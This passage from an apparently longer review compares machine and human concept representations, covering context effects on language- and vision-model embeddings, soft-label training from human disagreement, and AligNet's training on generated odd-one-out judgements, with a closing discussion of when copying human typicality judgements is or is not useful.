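When the threshold adapted to the variety of the examples, the vision transformer came close to matching adults after broad teaching. The two pictures it rejected, the turtle and a red railway car, were among the three that adults chose least often. Its main error was to extend words too far after three examples of one basic kind. Luck may partly explain why it did best of the eight models, and Vera designed this comparison after seeing the adults' results. Still, the result suggests that a similarity-based learner can imitate some of people's reasoning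 about examples if it takes the examples' variety into account.

### Ordering the same animals in different ways

The other kind of intervention changes the context and keeps the category the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did this with Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024. They gave the model a few descriptions, each followed by the word it describes. Then they gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and it had to supply the word. They used the model's internal state just before its answer as the embedding of the concept. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

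The model gave the right word for 80% of everyday objects after one example and for 89% after 24. The number of examples before the description also affected the embeddings. The similarities among objects were compared with those from a prompt with 120 examples, and the correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a stable structure of concepts that does not depend on context. But the examples were definitions of randomly chosen objects. Reading such a list would probably not change people's judgments of how typical a robin is, so this is not the kind of context that matters in the human experiments.

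Xu and colleagues then sorted 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food, using their embeddings. A prototype method assigned each object to the category whose average embedding was nearest, leaving the object itself out of the average. It was right 90.9% of the time. An exemplar method, which compared the object with every member of each category, was right 87.5% of the time. Both methods were less accurate with older word embeddings.

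This small difference does not show that the model uses prototypes. The researchers, not the model, applied both methods to the embeddings, and with so many dimensions the two often do about equally well, as Battleday and colleagues found in their simulation. The exemplar method also differed from the generalized context model by averaging the similarities to a category's members instead of summing them, so a close neighbour in a category with 10 members counts ten times as much as an equally close one in a category with 100. This may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. Both figures were scored against the correct category, not people's choices, so neither measures how well the model matches human categorisation.

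The most relevant test used people's ratings of particular features, such as how large, fast or dangerous various animals are. For size, Xu and colleagues showed the model a whale and an ant as the two extremes, then prompted it for the other animals. They drew a line in the embedding space from the ant to the whale and used each animal's position along it as its predicted size. The same method can order animals by speed or danger if the extremes are changed.

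Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of them. Leaving out the two extreme items lowered the median only to 0.80. The model can therefore order the same animals in several ways, whereas a single cosine with "animal" gives only one order.

However, the prompt told the model which feature to use, whereas Roth and Shoben's subjects, reading a sentence about milking, had to work out for themselves what would make an animal a good example. The ratings were also of size and speed rather than typicality, and a whale can be the largest animal on the list without being the best example.

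The embeddings were worse at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. They predicted 52% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing and a noise ceiling of about 68%. Most of the errors came when people had relied on colour, followed by texture and shape, which may be hard for a model to learn from text alone.

### Changing the other pictures

Pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart can be grouped by whether they contain an animal or a vehicle. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) added a fourth picture as context. When it showed a deer, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the deer chose the dog.

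Their method lets the context picture determine how the other pictures are compared. In ordinary cosine similarity, every number in the embeddings has the same weight. Here, a small added network computes new weights from the embedding of the deer, both for single numbers and for combinations of them. These weights resemble the attention weights in the generalized context model, except that they change with every context picture. The researchers trained the added network on about a million human choices and tested it on 125,710 others. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three vision models.

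| Vision model | Original embeddings | Adjusted, without context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |

The middle column shows the effect of adjusting the embeddings to human choices in the same way for every context. Taking the context into account added another 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain was similar for versions of these models that other researchers had already adjusted to human similarity judgements.

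These results look like strong evidence that context changes similarity, but Born and colleagues inferred people's odd-one-out choices from a different task. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with a picture the person had not picked, and counted the unpicked one as the odd one out. They acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen pictures are also more similar to each other than to the unpicked one.

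A model could therefore find the right answer just by picking the picture least like the deer. Suppose the similarity to the deer is 0.6 for the dog, 0.5 for the horse and cart, and 0.1 for the canoe. With one set of weights that the method allows, the score for each pair is the product of its two similarities to the deer. The dog and the cart get 0.30, the dog and the canoe 0.06, and the cart and the canoe 0.05. The dog and the cart score highest, so the canoe is the odd one out, whatever the other two have in common.

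The models without context had no access to the deer, so they could not use this shortcut. A better comparison would be a model that leaves out the picture with the lowest cosine similarity to the context picture. If the new method beat that model too, that would be much stronger evidence that the context had changed how the other pictures relate to each other.

### Context experiments that are missing

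None of these studies repeats Roth and Shoben's experiments. A direct test would ask a model to rate cows, goats, horses and mules as examples of animals, once after a sentence about milking and once after one about riding. Their drinks experiment would be harder to pass, because a model could not rank tea and milk correctly in both contexts using only their similarity to coffee.

The studies also leave out Barsalou's ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a burning house. These would be a good test of the word learners and of Xu and colleagues' prototype method, because both start from an average, while people judge the members of such categories by an ideal. A language model might do better if it can work out the ideal from the goal. Researchers would need to test this with goals that are new to both the model and people, since lists of things to save from a fire are easy to find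 online.

Combinations such as "pet fish" are missing too. Researchers could get a model's separate ratings for each part of a combination and for the whole. The combinations would need to be unfamiliar, because so many texts about concepts use the example of a guppy as a good pet fish. Researchers could also check whether a model contradicts itself as Hampton's subjects did about elevators and desk lamps.

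The learning experiments measure which category a network assigns an item to, but not how typical it rates the members of a category it has just learned. They also provide no information suggesting that one feature matters more than another. Lin and Murphy gave people such information by describing the same unfamiliar tool as either a trap or a sprayer. Researchers could run the same test on a model that accepts pictures and text.

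## Training models on graded human judgements

Most researchers train a model on ordinary text or labelled pictures and compare it with people afterwards. Others use people's graded judgements as the training target, to test whether this makes the model more human-like and whether it also improves performance on the model's task.

### Soft labels

Suppose 100 people look at a small, blurred picture, and 60 call it a bird, 35 a plane and 5 something else. The usual practice is to train the network only on the majority's answer, "bird", which the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a hard label. A soft label keeps the whole distribution, here 60%, 35% and 5%.

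Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy mentioned earlier:

loss = −(p₁ × ln q₁ + p₂ × ln q₂ + p₃ × ln q₃)

Each p is the label's probability for an answer, and each q is the network's probability for the same answer. The table gives the loss for three predictions.

| Network's prediction (bird, plane, other) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
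|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 60%, 5%, 35% | 0.51 | 1.41 |

With the hard label, the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to "bird". Training keeps pushing that probability towards 100%, whether the network's second guess is a plane or something else. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal people's. This minimum is 0.82 rather than 0 because people disagree. Researchers often subtract it, and the remainder, called the KL divergence, is 0 for a perfect match. The KL divergence is 1.03 for the first prediction and 0.58 for the third.

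A cheaper method, label smoothing, takes a little probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the answers. This makes a network less confident, but it treats every picture as equally ambiguous and gives "plane" and "frog" the same probability for a picture of a bird.

### Learning from people's disagreement

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) trained eight kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10H, the dataset described earlier of half a million human choices about small pictures. They trained the same classifiers on hard labels for comparison.

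On other pictures from the same collection, soft labels raised the average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. The gain was larger on pictures that differed more from the training set. On the most distant set, which included gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and the cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. (Most people would not call a zebra a horse, so a higher score on this test does not always mean closer agreement with people.)

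Peterson and colleagues also compared several kinds of label, using classifiers already trained on 50,000 ordinary pictures. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) for one of these classifiers, VGG. "Mixup" blends pairs of pictures and blends their labels in the same proportions.

| Labels in the final training | Error against people's choices | Error against the official labels of 2,000 new pictures |
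|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| One human distribution per category | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| One human distribution per picture | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on how people labelled each individual picture helped VGG to predict people's choices. On the new pictures, however, it helped little more than training on which categories people confuse on average, and another classifier, PyramidNet, did slightly better with the averages (0.32 against 0.35). Much of the practical benefit may therefore come from learning which categories look alike, such as cats and dogs, rather than which pictures are ambiguous.

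Soft labels made the classifiers modestly more robust to attacks. The simpler attack changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Soft labels improved accuracy under this attack for five of the eight classifiers and raised the average from about 21% to 25%. A stronger attack, which repeats such steps many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones. The loss rose more slowly with soft labels, but this may be partly because those classifiers were less confident in their wrong answers.

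When researchers collect new labels, they also correct mistakes in the old ones, which could raise accuracy by itself. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from that of soft labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people whether pictures of handwritten and computer-generated digits showed each of the ten digits, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as possible answers and about six people per picture. They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels.

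For handwritten digits that people disagreed about, training one network, LeNet, on majority labels left its accuracy almost unchanged at 74%, while training on soft labels raised it to 77%. Soft labels had a bigger effect on the KL divergence from people's answers, which was 0.67, compared with 1.66 for majority labels. For the computer-generated digits, people's majority answer differed from the original label about a third of the time, so correcting the labels mattered much more, but soft labels still added 4 to 7 percentage points of accuracy. These networks and pictures are very simple, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for natural photographs or text.

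Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used a newer vision model, DINOv2, and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings. On 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, chosen to include many that people disagree about, soft labels left accuracy at about 78% but reduced the KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.41. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, soft labels also raised accuracy, from 51.8% to 55.3%. On judgements of politeness, accuracy stayed the same but the match with people's distribution improved. Soft labels therefore improve the match to human uncertainty more consistently than they improve accuracy.

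Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their judgements is the correct answer, not a noisy estimate of one. This is convincing for politeness, which depends on how people take a remark, but less so for CIFAR-10H, where people disagree mainly because the pictures are blurred. A network that could identify the animals more reliably should be more confident than people are.

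### Ten million generated judgements

Soft labels for ten categories give little information about how thousands of kinds of things relate to one another. The odd-one-out choices that Zheng and colleagues collected are better suited to this, and the dataset, called THINGS, has since grown to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. But it covers only 1,854 objects, with one picture each. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that a large vision model trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfits them and loses much of what it had learned before.

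In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a method they call AligNet. They first made a "teacher" that imitates people's choices by adding one step to SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match pictures with text. The added step reweights and recombines the numbers in the model's embeddings, and the rest of the model was left unchanged. A penalty kept this step from disturbing the similarities between closely related pictures.

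To predict a choice, the teacher computes the similarity of each pair in a trio and converts the three similarities to probabilities, as a classifier does with its scores. If a fox and a cat are more similar to each other than either is to a starfish, the starfish is the most likely odd one out. The researchers trained the added step on estimates of how people's choices would divide, as well as on single choices. The added step raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the noise ceiling is about 66.7%.

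Next, they used the teacher to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They made ten million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to calculate the probabilities for each trio. Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

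The researchers tested the students against new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Each trio contained pictures from three different categories, three pictures from one category, or two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of trios for which each model agreed with the majority of people. "Copying only" means that the student learned from the teacher before the teacher had learned from people.

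| Model | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-B, copying only | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| ViT-B, AligNet | 67.7 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2, original | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| DINOv2, copying only | 49.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 68.6 | 62.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person against the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

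The original ViT-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet, was barely better than chance (33.3%) when the three pictures came from different categories. Nearly two-thirds of its improvement there came from copying a stronger model, which involved no human choices. Copying alone made DINOv2 worse, so its improvement depended on the human data. Several AligNet figures are higher than the human figures, but the human figures are for typical individuals and are not a noise ceiling.

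The training also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. For trios from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), also reports a test on cases where an AligNet model disagreed with one trained without human judgements. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model.

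The training also helped with ordinary vision tasks. When models learned new categories from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of pets rose 2.7-fold. All the models also got better at recognising unfamiliar kinds within a category, such as poodles and German shepherds after learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers. SigLIP-So400m also improved on this test when the researchers trained it on the generated judgements. The teacher was based on SigLIP-So400m itself, so the gain can't have come from copying a stronger model.

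Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But ViT-B still classified only about 15% of these photographs correctly, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse on corrupted pictures and drawings.

### What the judgements leave out

These methods mainly teach a model which things resemble each other and when people are unsure. Before training, for example, ViT-B's embeddings of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, they were closer to those of other animals.

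Such training need not improve a model's typicality gradient. If every bird's embedding moved halfway towards the average bird, birds would become more similar to one another and easier to tell from fish. But all the distances from the average would shrink by half, so a model that ranked the penguin as more typical than the robin would still do so. None of these studies collected typicality ratings or tested the trained models against any.

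The closest evidence comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues, who tested their models on six sets of photographs that people had rated for similarity in a study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. ViT-B's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.70 on the mixed set. But training on human judgements gave no apparent advantage for fruit, vegetables and furniture, three of the categories that Rosch studied. Muttenthaler's team suspects that THINGS contains too few comparisons of such objects.

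An AligNet model also takes no account of context. It has one embedding for each picture, so the similarity of two pictures is the same in every situation, although Born and colleagues have since shown how a further picture can change the weights. Odd-one-out choices also do not record people's reasons. If two people reject the starfish, one because it lives in the sea and the other because it has no fur, the model receives the same answer from both. Training on these choices therefore helps little with cases like Medin and Shoben's straight boomerang, where people's judgement depends on what a feature is for.

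### Whether models should copy human gradients

One reason to train models on people's judgements is to make the models' mistakes easier to anticipate. Peterson and colleagues argue that a network that confuses a dog with a cat generalises better than one that confuses it with a truck, and that the difference matters in uses such as driverless cars. Their soft labels made the classifiers' second guesses more like people's, by about 5%. This does not yet show that users can foresee a classifier's mistakes. To test that, researchers would need to ask users to predict the errors before seeing them.

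The other main reason to train models on graded human judgements is better generalisation, for which AligNet provides the stronger evidence. Its results support teaching models how people relate broad categories such as animals and vehicles. They don't show that models should also learn to rank robins as more typical birds than penguins, and learning that ranking could make a model worse at counting birds.

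There may also be no single human gradient to copy. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) points out that groups can hold incompatible views, each with its own consensus. For example, some people associate leadership with authority and quick decisions, and others with collaboration. Suppose one group rates an authoritative manager 6 out of 7 as an example of a leader and a collaborative one 2, while a second, equally large group does the opposite. Both managers average 4, which is neither group's view. Soft labels have a similar weakness because they do not distinguish firm disagreement from shared doubt, as in Hampton's chess example.

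Gürkan and Suchow keep one set of embeddings and learn separate weights for each group, inferring the number of groups from the answers. In tests on judgements of risk, healthy food, leadership, first impressions and humour, their method predicted the degree of consensus better than earlier methods. It accounts for differences between groups, but not for differences between one person's goals.

Separate weights would also not remove stereotypes that a whole group shares. Gürkan and Suchow mention that researchers already fit embeddings to people's answers to model stereotypes and prejudices. For that purpose, a model should reproduce the bias, but using the same scores to make decisions is dangerous. If raters considered men more typical engineers than women, a program that sorted job applications by typicality would put women at a disadvantage. It would be using typicality as a measure of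 membership, although a woman who is an engineer is fully one.

Some tasks also have a right answer, whatever most people think. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of someone who writes a 7 that most readers take for a 1. A bank processing a handwritten payment needs the number the writer meant. It can use disagreement among readers to choose which payments to check, but should not use it to set the amount. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise accept that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

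For most of these uses, training typicality as a separate output would make more sense than building it into the category label. The same embeddings could then support both a strict decision about whether something is a bird, which would suit a wildlife survey, and a prediction of how typical a particular group of people would find it, which would suit a conversation.
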